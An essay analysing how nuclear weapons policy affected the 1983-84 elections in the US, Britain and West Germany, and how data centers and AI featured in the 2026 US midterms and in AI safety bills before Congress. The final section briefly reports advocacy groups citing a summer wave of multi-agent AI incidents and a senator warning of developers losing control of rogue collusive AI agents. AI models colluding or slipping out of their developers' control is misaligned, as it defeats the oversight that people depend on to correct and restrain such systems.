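In November 1984 Reagan beat Mondale by 59 percent to 41 and carried every state except Minnesota. Yet Mondale supported the nuclear freeze, which about 70 percent of Americans favored, and Reagan opposed it. Even if the other 30 percent had all voted for Reagan, freeze supporters would still have cast about half of his votes.

Voters who named the arms race as an important issue were more likely than other voters to vote for Mondale. There were too few of them to change the outcome, and voters who cared about military strength mostly chose Reagan.

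### Why freeze supporters voted for Reagan

A Gallup poll from May 1983 helps explain why so many people favored a freeze but still voted for its main opponent. According to Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*, 60 percent of evangelical Christians and 75 percent of everyone else favored an immediate, verifiable freeze. But about three quarters of the public did not believe the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection, which a verifiable freeze would require. Only 22 percent wanted the United States to freeze its weapons alone.

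Jim Bell, a Gallup consultant, thought people were treating the freeze as a hypothetical question. They would welcome one if the Soviets allowed inspections, but did not expect this. Someone who thought this way had little reason to reject Reagan for opposing the freeze. In the same poll, 43 percent of the public approved of how he was dealing with nuclear arms and 34 percent disapproved.

The economy gave many people a reason to vote for Reagan. *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1984) reports the results of an ABC News exit poll in 46 states and the District of Columbia. In that poll, 49 percent of voters felt better off than four years earlier, and they backed Reagan by 84 percent to 15. The 20 percent who felt worse off backed Mondale by 85 percent to 14. Together, these two groups gave Reagan a lead equal to almost 20 percent of all votes, slightly more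 than his margin of victory. Party loyalty probably accounts for some of that lead.

### How many votes the arms race moved

In the ABC survey, the nuclear freeze was "in the minds of 16 percent of the voters", as The Christian Science Monitor put it, and two-thirds of those voters backed Mondale. The newspaper did not give the question's wording, but ABC News (1985) describes a questionnaire on which people filled in their own answers, including their reasons for voting as they did. Voters may have marked the freeze as one of several influences, so it probably did not decide the vote of everyone in the 16 percent.

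TIME's *Election '84* (1984) reported exit polls in which one in five voters cited military spending as the main factor in their vote, and 61 percent of those voters chose Mondale. The magazine called military spending the only issue that seemed to have hurt Reagan. But people can oppose military spending because of the budget deficit, without worrying much about nuclear war.

The Republicans' House campaign committee commissioned its own study, Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Post Election Study* (1984), which interviewed 3,000 adults by telephone in the three weeks after the election. Interviewers asked an open question, "Were any particular issues important to you in this election?" They then asked which ones, and tried to get at least two answers. Seventeen percent named the economy, 14 percent taxes, and 11 percent the nuclear arms race, a category that included disarmament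 and missile defense.

Only 2 percent named military spending or the military buildup, a tenth of the figure in TIME. Another 9 percent named a strong defense. The exit polls may have got their larger figure by asking voters to choose from a list that included military spending.

| Survey | Issue | Share who named it | How they voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC exit poll | nuclear freeze | 16% | about 67% for Mondale |
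| Exit polls in TIME | military spending, as the main factor | about 20% | 61% for Mondale |
| Market Opinion Research | nuclear arms race | 11% | about 51% for Mondale |
| Market Opinion Research | all answers about war, peace or the arms race | 14% | about 52% for Mondale |
| Market Opinion Research | all answers about defense | 11% | about 71% for Reagan |

The firm's report gives the share of each candidate's voters who named an issue. The last column uses those shares to calculate how the people who named each issue voted. These results could be off by a few points because the firm rounded its percentages. People who named the arms race split evenly, which was a good result for Mondale because Reagan led him by about 61 percent to 39 in the whole sample.

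These figures allow a generous estimate of how many votes the issue moved. If voters with the freeze in mind would otherwise have voted like everyone else, about 64 percent for Reagan, then the freeze cut his national margin by about 10 points. The exit poll figures on military spending give nearly the same result. In the Republican study, a similar calculation for everyone who named war, peace or the arms race gives only about 4 points.

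All these estimates are probably too high, because many people who named these issues would have voted for Mondale anyway. Reagan won by 18 points, and would still have won by about 7 if every voter who had the freeze in mind had chosen Mondale.

Concern about defense moved votes toward Reagan. By the same method, it added almost 3 points to his margin in the Republican study, offsetting more than half of what he lost over war and peace. In the ABC survey, 18 percent of Reagan's supporters called his enthusiasm for military strength crucial, and another 11 percent cited his tough foreign policy. Together, these two groups made up about 17 percent of all voters, compared with about 11 percent who had the freeze in mind and voted for Mondale.

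Many people feared Reagan himself, but most of them voted against him. Interviewers for the National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys run from the University of Michigan, spoke to 2,257 people before the 1984 election and to most of them again afterward. They asked each person whether either candidate had ever made them feel afraid. Among Mondale's voters, 47 percent said Reagan had, compared with 11 percent of Reagan's own voters. The interviewers didn't ask what people feared, and some may have been thinking of cuts to social programs. Whatever they feared, Reagan lost no additional votes when people who already opposed him became frightened.

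### The three conditions for voting on foreign affairs

Aldrich, Sullivan and Borgida (1989) argued in *Foreign Affairs and Issue Voting* that foreign policy can influence elections when people have attitudes about it, those attitudes come to mind during the campaign, and the candidates offer clearly different policies. They disagreed with the many political scientists who had thought for decades that Americans knew too little about foreign affairs to vote on them.

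They tested these conditions with data from the 1980 and 1984 National Election Studies and a Gallup survey of their own. Interviewers asked people to place themselves and both candidates on seven-point scales, such as one running from large cuts in defense spending to large increases. In *The Last Waltz?*, Baker (2000) applied the same method to the 1992 election and included the earlier results for comparison.

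To pass all four steps of the test, a respondent had to give their own position, place both candidates on the issue, see a difference between them, and put the Democrat on the more liberal side. In 1984 about 55 percent passed on the average foreign policy issue and 53 percent on the average domestic issue, so voters were about as able to vote on foreign policy as on domestic policy. But nearly half could not have based a vote on the typical issue of either kind, because they did not know where the candidates stood.

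To see whether these attitudes came to mind, Aldrich and colleagues looked at what people called the country's most important problem. In 1984, 34 percent named a problem in foreign affairs or defense, up from 32 percent in 1980. This category is much broader than nuclear war.

They then used probit analysis, a statistical method for outcomes with two possible values, to predict whether each person voted Republican or Democratic. Their model included views on foreign issues, views on domestic issues, party identification and opinions of the candidates. All four were strongly related to the vote. A later review, *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006), summarizes the result as showing that foreign policy views affected votes at least as much as domestic ones.

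This is compatible with Mondale's defeat, because an issue can affect many individual votes and barely change the result. In the 1984 National Election Studies, 53 percent of Mondale's voters wanted to cut defense spending and 20 percent wanted to increase it. Among Reagan's voters, 18 percent wanted a cut and 46 percent an increase. In the two groups together, about 35 percent wanted an increase and 33 percent a cut. If everyone had voted on defense spending alone, the election would have been close.

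The relationship may also run partly in the other direction, since some people probably chose Reagan for other reasons and then adopted his views on defense. Controlling for party and for opinions of the candidates reduces this problem, but surveys taken during a single campaign cannot remove it.

In 2003, Anand and Krosnick also pointed out that the National Election Studies asked about foreign issues because those issues were already prominent, so the results might not apply to foreign policy in general. That is a serious objection to a broad claim about foreign affairs, but it matters less for nuclear weapons, which were prominent in the early 1980s.

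### Whether Reagan's new tone removed the difference

Surveys suggest that nuclear policy still distinguished Reagan from Mondale in 1984, despite Reagan's conciliatory speech that January and his meeting with the Soviet foreign minister that September. On seven-point scales, voters saw the two candidates as an average of 2.17 points apart on foreign issues, slightly more than the 2.10 points between Reagan and Carter in 1980, according to the figures in Baker. The average distances on domestic issues were smaller, at 1.89 points in 1984 and 1.60 in 1980.

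The National Election Studies compared the two candidates' voters on three foreign issues, which were defense spending, Central America and cooperation with Russia. The comparison did not include the freeze, so the candidates could have seemed closer on arms control than on those issues.

When Market Opinion Research asked people to name the most important differences between Reagan and Mondale, 8 percent named the arms race or arms control (11 percent of Mondale's voters and 6 percent of Reagan's). Eighteen percent named taxes, and only 2 percent said there were no differences. Mondale had said he would raise taxes to cut the deficit, and according to TIME, about a quarter of voters gave a possible tax increase as their reason for voting against him.

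Reagan's new tone may have helped him by making his re-election seem less dangerous to people who disagreed with him about the freeze. No before-and-after comparison exists to confirm this. His pollster's fear that nuclear war was a "huge vulnerability" suggests that the campaign wanted to reassure such people. By the autumn, Reagan's opponents also had fewer frightening statements to quote.

Voters saw much less difference on nuclear weapons in House races. In the Republican study, only 1 percent of respondents named the arms race when asked for the most important differences between the two candidates in their district, and 37 percent could not name any difference. A member who had voted for both the freeze and the MX missile therefore had little to fear from most voters.

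About a fifth of Reagan's supporters voted for a Democrat for the House. Eight percent of these voters named the arms race as an important issue, compared with 9 percent of all his supporters. Their share would probably have been higher if they had wanted Congress to restrain him on nuclear weapons. They were somewhat more likely than his other supporters to name a strong military.

### Keeping the peace and keeping the country strong

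Each party had an advantage on one part of the nuclear issue. Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues trace this to 1972, when the Democratic nominee, George McGovern, promised to bring American troops home from Vietnam within six months. From then on, voters saw the Democrats as the party of peace but also as "soft" on defense and communism, which gave the Republicans a lasting advantage on foreign policy as a whole.

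The Democrats' private poll of August 1983 shows the same division. Voters preferred Democrats for limiting the arms race and Republicans for ensuring a strong defense. In the ABC exit poll, voters mainly liked Mondale because they thought he was fair and would avoid a war. Twenty percent of Reagan's supporters said he would "keep America strong".

A Democrat who talked about nuclear war could therefore remind voters of his party's advantage and its weakness at once. Voters who feared war because of the number of missiles would prefer Mondale, while those who thought Soviet superiority made war more likely would prefer Reagan. When a poll counts both groups as worried about nuclear war, the total is little help in predicting which candidate will benefit.

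Voters' views of the candidates made the weakness worse. In the National Election Studies, 71 percent said that "provides strong leadership" described Reagan well, and 49 percent said so of Mondale. TIME reported that leadership was the deciding issue for 28 percent of voters, and that 83 percent of them chose Reagan. Many people would want a strong leader to negotiate with Moscow, even if they preferred the other candidate's proposal.

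By November 1984, the Republican position on arms control attracted more people than it repelled. Market Opinion Research had read people a list of aspects of the party and asked whether each attracted or repelled them.

| Republican position or connection | Attracted | Pushed away |
|---|---|---|
| National defense | 57% | 23% |
| "Tough-minded approach toward the Soviet Union" | 57% | 21% |
| Nuclear arms control | 49% | 28% |
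| Opposition to abortion | 29% | 36% |
| Connection with the preacher Jerry Falwell | 9% | 44% |

The question did not ask people to compare the parties, and the interviews took place just after Reagan had won a landslide. "Tough-minded" is also a flattering description. Still, people said that abortion and Falwell pushed them away from the party, so they were not approving of everything Republican. The party's position on arms control probably did not lose it many votes overall.

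### Britain in 1983

Nuclear weapons ranked high among voters' concerns in Britain's June 1983 general election, and the main parties clearly disagreed about them. The Labour Party, led by Michael Foot, promised to give up Britain's nuclear weapons without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government wanted to keep them and to accept American cruise missiles.

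*British defence policy* (1987), a history of how the parties came to disagree, cites polls showing that defense quickly became more important to voters. In 1979 only 2 percent of people told Gallup that defense policy had affected their vote. By 1983 defense ranked second to unemployment as an influence on voters. The Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep nuclear arms, compared with their largest lead on defense policy in the 1970s of 27 points.

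Labour's policy was unpopular even with its own supporters. In a 1980 Gallup poll, 26 percent of Labour voters thought giving up nuclear weapons was a good idea and 61 percent thought it was a bad one. In 1983, 42 percent of people who considered abandoning the party gave defense as their main reason.

*The nuclear weapons issue in the 1983 British general election* (1986) compares people's views on the subject with their votes and concludes that Labour's perceived hostility to nuclear weapons lost the party a considerable number of votes on balance. Many voters supported the weapons in principle but disliked Britain's lack of control over the American ones on its soil. The study suggests that Labour might have reduced its losses, or even gained votes, if it had concentrated on that lack of control.

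Labour's share of the vote fell from 36.9 percent in 1979 to 28.3 percent in 1983. Of the people who considered leaving the party, 42 percent did so mainly because of defense. If defense also explained 42 percent of the fall in Labour's share, it would account for about 3.6 points. This estimate is rough because many people who consider leaving a party stay with it. The Conservatives won by about 15 points, so Labour would have lost by a wide margin even with those votes.

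Labour's defeat had other causes too. Vision of Britain's *1983 General Election* (1983) points to Britain's victory in the Falklands War and to the departure of senior Labour politicians, who founded the Social Democratic Party. The new party's alliance with the Liberals won almost as many votes as Labour. Labour was also far behind before the campaign began. In January, Gallup had the Conservatives at 44 percent and Labour at about 31, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Public Opinion Background Note 146* (1983), a Conservative polling memo. Defense could already have caused some of that deficit, because Labour's conference had voted for unilateral disarmament in 1982.

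Labour's leaders made the policy harder to defend by disagreeing about it. Denis Healey, the deputy leader, said Britain would keep its Polaris submarines "unless the Russians cut their forces aimed at us". Foot said a vote for Labour was a vote for a Britain without nuclear weapons. A Conservative campaign brief, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1983), set the two statements side by side. Labour risked blame from voters who disliked the policy without assuring those who liked it that the party would carry it out.

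The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Foot had helped to found, says it is a myth that disarmament lost Labour the election, and that the party's leaders later used this myth to justify supporting nuclear weapons. At Labour's 1983 conference, Fenner Brockway argued that more people had voted to end the Trident and cruise missile programs than had voted for Thatcher. Both programs were less popular than nuclear weapons in general, and in 1986 only 13 percent of the public supported buying Trident. But opposition to these missiles did not amount to support for giving up all nuclear weapons.

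Poll results on nuclear weapons depended heavily on how the question was worded. Two Gallup polls taken within weeks of each other in 1985 seemed to show opposite majorities, as Laurence (1985) reported in the Daily Telegraph. In the poll for a group that campaigned against CND, 68 percent favored keeping the British bomb as long as the Russians had theirs. In the poll for CND, more people opposed a nuclear arsenal than supported one. The mention of the Russians probably mattered a great deal, and the Conservatives could repeat it throughout an election campaign.

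Thatcher's government had worried that Trident and cruise missiles would lose it votes, according to cabinet papers described in openDemocracy's *Pro nuclear propaganda in 1983 lessons for 2013* (2013), an antinuclear article. This gave the protesters some leverage. Labour weakened that leverage by offering voters a choice between the missiles and unilateral disarmament, because many who disliked the missiles disliked disarmament more.

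The episode gave opponents of disarmament leverage over Labour, because party leaders came to believe that supporting disarmament lost elections. The Conservatives' advantage on defense also lasted. In July 1995, 45 percent of people who considered defense important preferred Conservative policy and 19 percent preferred Labour's, according to Ipsos' *Best Party On Key Issues*. Labour still won a landslide less than two years later, in an election mostly about other issues.

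### West Germany in 1983

In Britain the nuclear issue divided the two traditional parties, while in West Germany a new party, the Greens, made it a central cause. The Greens had grown out of the environmental and peace movements, and they opposed the American missiles due to arrive at the end of 1983. In the March 1983 federal election, they won 5.6 percent of the vote, up from 1.5 percent in 1980, and took 27 seats, their first in the national parliament.

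The missile dispute helped the Greens, but it can't explain their whole gain, because they also campaigned against nuclear power and pollution. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's coalition, which was prepared to accept the missiles if negotiations with Moscow failed, won almost 56 percent of the vote. Unemployment had passed two million, and many voters trusted Kohl's parties more to improve the economy.

West Germany's electoral system gave a small group of committed voters more influence than they would have had in Britain. It awarded seats in proportion to votes among parties that won at least 5 percent. In Britain, the leading candidate in each district takes the seat, and the alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats won about a quarter of the vote but only 23 of 650 seats. The Greens, with 5.6 percent spread across the country, would probably have won none there.

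The Greens' seats in parliament gave them no leverage over Kohl, who had a majority without them. On November 22, 1983, parliament approved the missiles by 286 votes to 226.

The Greens had more influence on the Social Democrats, who were competing with them for antinuclear voters. Helmut Schmidt, the previous Social Democratic chancellor, had been a leading supporter of the missile plan. After the party fell from 42.9 to 38.2 percent of the vote, its conference voted overwhelmingly against deployment that November. Many members had opposed the missiles before the election, so losing votes to the Greens was probably only one reason for the change. By then the Social Democrats were in opposition and could not stop the deployment.

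## What candidates did about AI in the 2026 elections

In 1982, candidates argued about the nuclear freeze itself. The 2026 election was the first US national election in which many candidates raised AI, but they argued mostly about data centers and the companies that build them. Campaigns and outside groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars on advertisements that mentioned AI, and governors of both parties toughened their positions before the vote. Very little of this concerned catastrophic risk from AI, which Congress was working on at the same time, largely for reasons other than the campaign.

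### Advertising against data centers

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, searched the captions of television and radio commercials and the political ad libraries of Meta and Google. Its report, *The AI Election* (2026), identifies 136 federal and governors' races with messages about "tech accountability" between July 1 and October 30, and cites estimates of $60 million in spending. The group says Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

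| Office | Races | Democratic campaigns | Republican campaigns | Races with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 100 | 91 | 18 | 9 |
| Senate | 17 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Governor | 19 | 18 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 136 | 125 | 28 | 17 |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Both parties used these messages in more than a third of the governors' races on the list but in only 9 percent of the House races. Governors have more direct power over data centers, through permits and state tax breaks, which may be why more Republicans running for governor felt they had to address them.

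The $60 million figure is probably far too low, because the group had no access to AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ad spending. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) cited AdImpact data showing that, by late October, Democrats had spent $140 million on general election ads about data centers, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million.

After the vote, the advocacy group Climate Power cited a later AdImpact total of $311 million in ad spending across 137 races, including $234 million from Democrats and $71 million from Republicans, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. That total covered any ad that mentioned AI data centers and may have included the primaries. These totals overstate how much campaigns spent on the subject itself, because an ad that attacks an opponent over prices and mentions data centers once would count in full.

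Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for commercials that were overtly positive about data centers, and the firm could not find any. More than half of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing. In one state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, where residents had fought a planned cluster of data centers, the two parties spent about equally, for a total of more than $4 million.

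### What the messages were about

Most of the messages were about household bills or corporate influence. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said Big Tech's data centers were raising people's bills. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires", as quoted in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Annie Andrews, who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, called the Republican incumbent "Data Center Darline" and accused her of neglecting the cost of living.

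Tech Oversight also found candidates who called for pauses in data center construction, promised to protect children, or linked AI to denials of health coverage. Some warned of "AI's dangers", a phrase that could cover harmful chatbots and lost jobs as well as catastrophe. The group does not give a count for each theme.

Its search may also have missed ads about catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, because the listed terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "artificial intelligence", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The search also picked up ads not about AI, such as attacks on Republicans over money from technology billionaires. The figure of 136 races is therefore a poor measure of how often candidates discussed AI, though it is a good measure of hostility to technology companies.

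Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, came closest of the candidates to campaigning on the risk of an AI catastrophe. He wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. But when he called AI the most important issue of the election, he tied it to jobs and affordability, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

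Curi also names two groups that ran ads about candidates' records on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which supports regulation, criticized members of both parties, while the Democratic group Tomorrow Together criticized Republicans. The two largest networks of AI super PACs mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads.

There were probably very few ads about catastrophe, if any. One reason may be that the parties did not clearly disagree about it. Newsweek used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' average scores were similar on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A Democrat could therefore draw a much clearer contrast with a Republican opponent on data centers than on AI safety.

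The winners' speeches had the same emphasis. "I do not work for data centers," Brown said on election night, in a clip collected in Hendrix's *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (2026). Andrews said local people should make decisions about their communities, "not the billionaires or data center companies".

### Governors who changed position

Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, declared in 2025 that his state was "all in on AI". The state had 16 data centers in operation, and companies were planning another 273. During Shapiro's successful 2026 re-election campaign, his Republican opponent attacked him for being too favorable to technology firms. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Shapiro then signed an executive order with new rules for approving data centers.

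In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running against Governor Greg Abbott, called on him to halt new data centers until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. Abbott instead endorsed an "audit" of data center development and ordered regulators to make sure it was not raising Texans' electricity bills. He also promised to seek tougher rules the following year and an end to the state's tax break for data centers, worth more than $1 billion a year (Levy 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

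That brought Abbott close to the Democrats on the tax break. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, had also called for ending it. They still differed mainly over the moratorium. Like the House members who voted for a milder "freeze" in 1982, Abbott adopted part of his critics' position while letting construction continue.

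Abbott lost to Hinojosa and Shapiro won, but neither result shows whether changing position helped. Abbott might have lost by more if he had kept his old position, and Shapiro was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

New York went furthest when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. Most other governors who acted chose milder measures. By Climate Power's count, at least 14 sitting Democratic governors had adopted or proposed rules that allow data centers to open but require them to run on clean power and pay for the costs they create.

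### Trump and the Republicans

President Trump kept defending data centers. In August he wrote that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". He said mayors and governors should want them for the jobs and taxes, but admitted that the industry needed "a little public relations help", Levy reported.

Trump was not on the ballot, but his party's campaign made it hard for Republican candidates to separate themselves from him. Newsweek reported that Republican officials were counting on him to turn out his supporters and that his super PAC spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads promoting him and his agenda. In some of the ads, he asked viewers to "pretend I'm on the ballot" (Butterfield 2026, *The $11 billion dollar question*).

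Husted's record was another obstacle. As Ohio's lieutenant governor, he had supported tax breaks for data centers and encouraged towns to build them. As a senator, he later sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. The bill failed, and Brown's advertising called Husted the "face of data centers".

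Some Republicans had criticized data centers before 2026. Fortune (2025) reported after that year's state elections that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was worried about their rapid spread and about electricity rates. In New Mexico, Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family, ran for a county commission as a Republican and told the Associated Press that farmers and ranchers were worried about their water. In Georgia's race for governor, the Republican Rick Jackson and the Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms attacked each other over data centers.

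A Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, cited by Brookings, found that candidates in both parties shifted from mostly positive to mostly negative comments about data centers. Republicans were more negative than Democrats. Newsweek, however, found that Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats were. The two studies covered different people, since many candidates were not in Congress, and Newsweek also counted votes. Some Republicans may also have criticized data centers online while supporting them in Washington, much as dozens of House members voted for both the nuclear freeze and the MX missile in 1983.

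### Whether opposing data centers won votes

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada and Ohio. PBS News (2026), in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, reports that the winners in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centers. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, sees signs that data centers influenced a surprise Democratic victory in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits voters' anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

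But Democrats had many other advantages. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices for groceries, housing and health care, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Garofalo, who works for a group critical of corporate power, thinks these factors predicted a Democratic victory but not its size. However, these factors could have had a larger effect than forecasters expected, so the surprising size of the victory is not evidence that data centers contributed to it.

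Newsweek offers a more specific argument. The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost, or 87 percent, were AI boosters by its scoring. To judge that figure, a reader would need to know how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. If the share was about the same, the score had nothing to do with who lost. The result was also weaker in the Senate, where two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores. (Newsweek gives this as 60 percent, but it is 40.)

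The most favorable figure for Democrats is their 21-point advantage on data centers in a poll Hart Research conducted for Climate Power. According to Climate Power, neither party had an advantage in August. Voters also said, by 56 percent to 20, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

Climate Power was in effect evaluating its own advice. Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) reported that the group, founded by the League of Conservation Voters, the Sierra Club and the Center for American Progress Action Fund, was already advising candidates in July to talk about pollution from data centers. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported that in August it sent a memo on the subject to the Democratic National Committee and the party's main campaign committees.

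A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result, and a change from no lead to 21 points is large. But a lead on one issue may not decide an election. Reagan carried 49 states in 1984, a year after Democrats led by 32 points on limiting the nuclear arms race.

In a monthly poll for POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026), the share of Americans who opposed a data center within three miles of their home rose from 28 percent in January to half in October. The poll also asked directly about candidates. Support for building data centers gave a candidate a slight advantage at the start of the year, but by October it made people more likely to oppose the candidate. The trend is good evidence that the more popular position had changed, but poor evidence of how many votes changed, since committed Democrats could give these answers without changing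 their votes.

### The Democrats who advertised on data centers

Reason cites contrary evidence from Dave Vorland, who reported in a post on X that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason does not describe the method, and "worse" could mean a smaller share of the vote or a smaller improvement on the party's previous result, which would have very different implications.

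If the pattern is a smaller share of the vote, it could appear even if the ads worked, because campaigns buy most of their ads in close races. According to Tech Oversight, technology messages appeared in every toss-up governor's race and 86 percent of toss-up Senate races.

| Democratic candidate | Party's usual margin | Margin in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seat, no data center ads | 20 points ahead | 26 points ahead | 6 points |
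| Competitive seat, data center ads | 6 points behind | 2 points ahead | 8 points |

The candidate who advertised won by a much smaller margin but improved more on the party's usual result. This objection would be weaker if Vorland compared changes from the usual result instead of margins. But Republicans spend the most defending competitive seats, which could have reduced the Democrats' improvement there whatever their ads were about.

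Another explanation, from *Reason*, is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats found it harder to stand out by opposing them. This may be true of Georgia, where both candidates for governor campaigned on the issue. It fits Ohio less well, because Republicans there ran no ads about data centers and Husted had a long record of supporting them.

Campaign professionals disagreed about whether the message worked. Before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and some candidates had begun to talk about them less. Tech Oversight argues that the message worked, noting that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them. It calls the choices of more than 130 Democratic campaigns "profound and decisive".

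Campaigns did not make those choices entirely independently. Democratic campaigns share pollsters and consultants, and Climate Power had sent its memo to committees that advise many of them. A commercial that blames data centers for high electricity bills may also test well because voters are angry about bills. To learn how much blaming data centers added, campaigns would have had to test the same commercial against a version that blamed utility companies.

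Trump's unpopularity is the hardest factor to separate out. He was the best-known defender of data centers, so voters who already disliked him had a reason to dislike data centers too. Reason magazine considers it silly to credit the Democrats' large margins to one issue, but concludes that voters punished Trump's party for his position. A fair test would compare Republicans in similar districts who took different positions on data centers, or show the ads to a random sample of voters and measure the effect.

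Opposition to data centers probably helped some Democrats a little, but the evidence does not support a larger claim. About 3 percent of voters ranked the issue first, and if even a modest share of them switched their votes, they could decide a close race.

### Whether either party owns the issue

Democrats had the advantage on data centers by November, but it was so recent that it barely counts as issue ownership. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more partisan over the previous six months. In the University of Massachusetts survey the following month, 76 percent of Democrats opposed data centers in their communities, compared with 52 percent of Republicans. Trump's continued support for data centers could make this partisan divide last.

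There is also evidence to the contrary. Shapiro was promoting AI development as recently as 2025. Members of building trades unions, a traditional Democratic constituency, work on a huge number of data center projects, and Levy reports that they defend the projects at town meetings. Climate Power advised candidates that data centers with clean power could appeal to liberals, college-educated women, voters of color and younger men. On the Republican side, ranchers and farmers were among the most determined local opponents of data centers. A Republican presidential candidate who broke with Trump on this subject in 2028 could win back many of them.

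Neither party has made AI catastrophic risk its own issue. Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar scores in Newsweek's safety category, which suggests that they had not yet divided on it by party, and a Republican wrote the first version of one of the main bills. Voters therefore had to learn each candidate's position separately, and candidates did little in 2026 to make their positions known.

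### The bills in Congress

Congress was working on the risks of advanced AI before the election. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. To avoid a patchwork of state rules, the bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

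Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties were also preparing an AI safety bill that month (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

The people pushing for legislation at that point mostly cited what AI systems had done. On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They gave "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts as their main reasons, and mentioned rising public concern only near the end, in an argument for preserving state laws. Three days earlier, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had written about experts' warnings and developers losing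 control of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

On November 19, 16 days after the vote, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, announced the outline of another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By December 4, they had turned the outline into a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act.

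*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much control they would give the government.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who would test models | Support on December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | independent organizations | Trahan; Obernolte had not formally joined |
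| MONITOR Act | government approval before an advanced model's release | independent organizations | Schiff; no Republican |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | government evaluators inside companies | Beyer, Jacobs and one Republican, Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development. It would let a Commerce Department office require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

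None of the three had become law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, although Trump could still veto a bill.

The largest change since the summer was in the treatment of state laws. The June draft would have overridden them, but none of the December bills would override state laws that are stronger than the federal rules. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The election may have contributed by strengthening the Democrats, but the summer's incidents may also have contributed. The advocacy groups had already demanded that stronger state laws be preserved in September, before voting began.

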